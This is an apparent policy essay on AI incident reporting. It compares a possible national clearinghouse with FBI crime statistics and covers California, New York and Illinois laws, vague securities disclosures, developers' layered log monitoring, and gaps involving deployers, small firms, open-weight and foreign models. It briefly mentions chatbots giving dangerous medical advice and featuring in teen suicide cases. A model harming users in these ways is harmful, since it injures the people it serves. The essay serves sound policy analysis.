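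If lawsuits are the main deterrent, companies may report in vague terms. Securities filings give some indication of how this could look. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents for which a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the event. In 746 of them (88 percent), the next filing left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that an incident had already occurred. Securities law gives companies different reasons for caution, but a clearinghouse that accepted general descriptions might receive similarly vague reports.

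Confidentiality would help less than it does in aviation, where thousands of pilots could have written any given report. There are so few leading chatbot companies that technical details might reveal which one filed a report, and removing those details would leave other developers with less to learn from.

### What developers can do that police cannot

Some obstacles that kept police agencies from reporting data to the FBI, such as software costs and a shortage of trained staff, hardly apply to the largest AI developers.

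Their products also produce records automatically. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring:

- Filters check what users type and what the model answers as the conversation happens.
- Slower and more thorough software then examines the exchanges that the filters flag.
- Other programs periodically search stored logs for problems that the faster checks missed.

A developer that learns of a new kind of failure can search its old logs for earlier cases, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement, whereas a police department can't go back and find burglaries that nobody noticed at the time. One company's report can therefore lead others to find their own incidents, so detection might improve as a clearinghouse grew.

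The 2026 disclosures also show that developers sometimes volunteer damaging information, so disclosure cannot be assumed to be close to zero.

But the companies chose what to look for and when to publish, and most of the disclosures involve events that appear in their own logs. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the conversation may look ordinary, and the injury happens elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues note that evidence of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and the businesses that build on a model, and that no single organization can see all of it. For some diffuse harms, detection depends entirely on the people affected.

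More monitoring also produces more false alarms for people to sort through, and storing more user data raises privacy concerns. A detection rate of 0.5 could therefore be too low for break-ins during internal tests and far too high for harm to a user's health. A single national capture rate would not show that difference.

### One state's law and most of the market

A state law that requires police to report crimes applies only to agencies in that state. California's covers departments serving about 39 million people, or 11 percent of the US population, and it has taken laws in more than 30 states to require reports from most of the country's police. California's AI law could cover most of the national chatbot market by itself, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have their headquarters in the state. Their chatbots receive 94 percent of American web visits to the seven leading chatbots.

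The New York and Illinois laws add less coverage than two more state mandates for police reporting would, because they apply to many of the same companies and define an incident the same way. New York's shorter deadline and the audits that Illinois will require could still improve compliance.

The wide reach applies only to a narrow class of events. A developer could comply with all three laws without reporting any cases of fraud, discrimination or bad medical advice. The clearinghouse would still depend on the same few companies to report those cases voluntarily. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that current rules leave the vast majority of AI deployments outside any incident reporting system.

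A national record would also require states to pass on what they learn. Arnold and Llerena warn that some of the state laws restrict sharing the assessments developers submit about their internal use of AI. They argue that the federal government often has the expertise and authority to act on national security risks, while a state emergency office may not.

Relying on one state's law is also risky because, if a federal rule replaced California's AI law, the state could stop receiving reports from nearly the whole market at once. By contrast, when Kentucky's computer system failed in the 1990s, the FBI lost only that state's crime data.

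### Who would still be missing

Much of the harm from AI involves organizations that laws on frontier AI are unlikely to cover. Allmendinger and colleagues linked more incidents to TikTok than to Anthropic, neither of which files with American securities regulators. A clearinghouse limited to the makers of leading chatbots would probably receive no reports about a video platform's recommendations.

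Companies that deploy someone else's AI may also be less prepared to report. In the same study, companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58 percent of incidents involving AI they supplied, but in only 24 percent of incidents involving AI they just deployed. One possible reason is that a supplier can change its model without telling the businesses that use it. A hospital might notice that its chatbot had started giving worse advice without knowing that the developer had updated the model. A clearinghouse would need reports from both the hospital and the developer to explain the incident.

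Smaller companies present a similar problem. The eight companies with the most disclosed incidents had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before 54 percent of their incidents, compared with 17 percent for the other 137 companies. These figures cover warnings to investors rather than incident reporting, but they suggest that the largest developers' behavior is a poor guide to that of other developers.

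A service can account for a larger share of serious harm than of use. Only 3 percent of American adults told Pew that they ever use Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. But it is popular with teenagers, whom surveys of adults leave out and who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases involving chatbots. If the company's models fall below the computing threshold in state laws, those laws don't require it to report, whatever its users' ages.

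Even willing developers could not fully report incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a copy runs on someone else's computer, the developer receives no logs and may never learn that an incident occurred. Counts of visits to the developer's website also exclude use of downloaded copies.

Traffic figures may understate the gap in coverage left by foreign developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, received only 1 percent of American visits to the seven chatbots in October 2026. But those figures count visits by the users' location, and the people harmed may be somewhere else. A criminal abroad could use a downloaded model to imitate an American woman's grandson and ask her for money. No developer would have a log of it, and the only report might be the one she makes to her local police.
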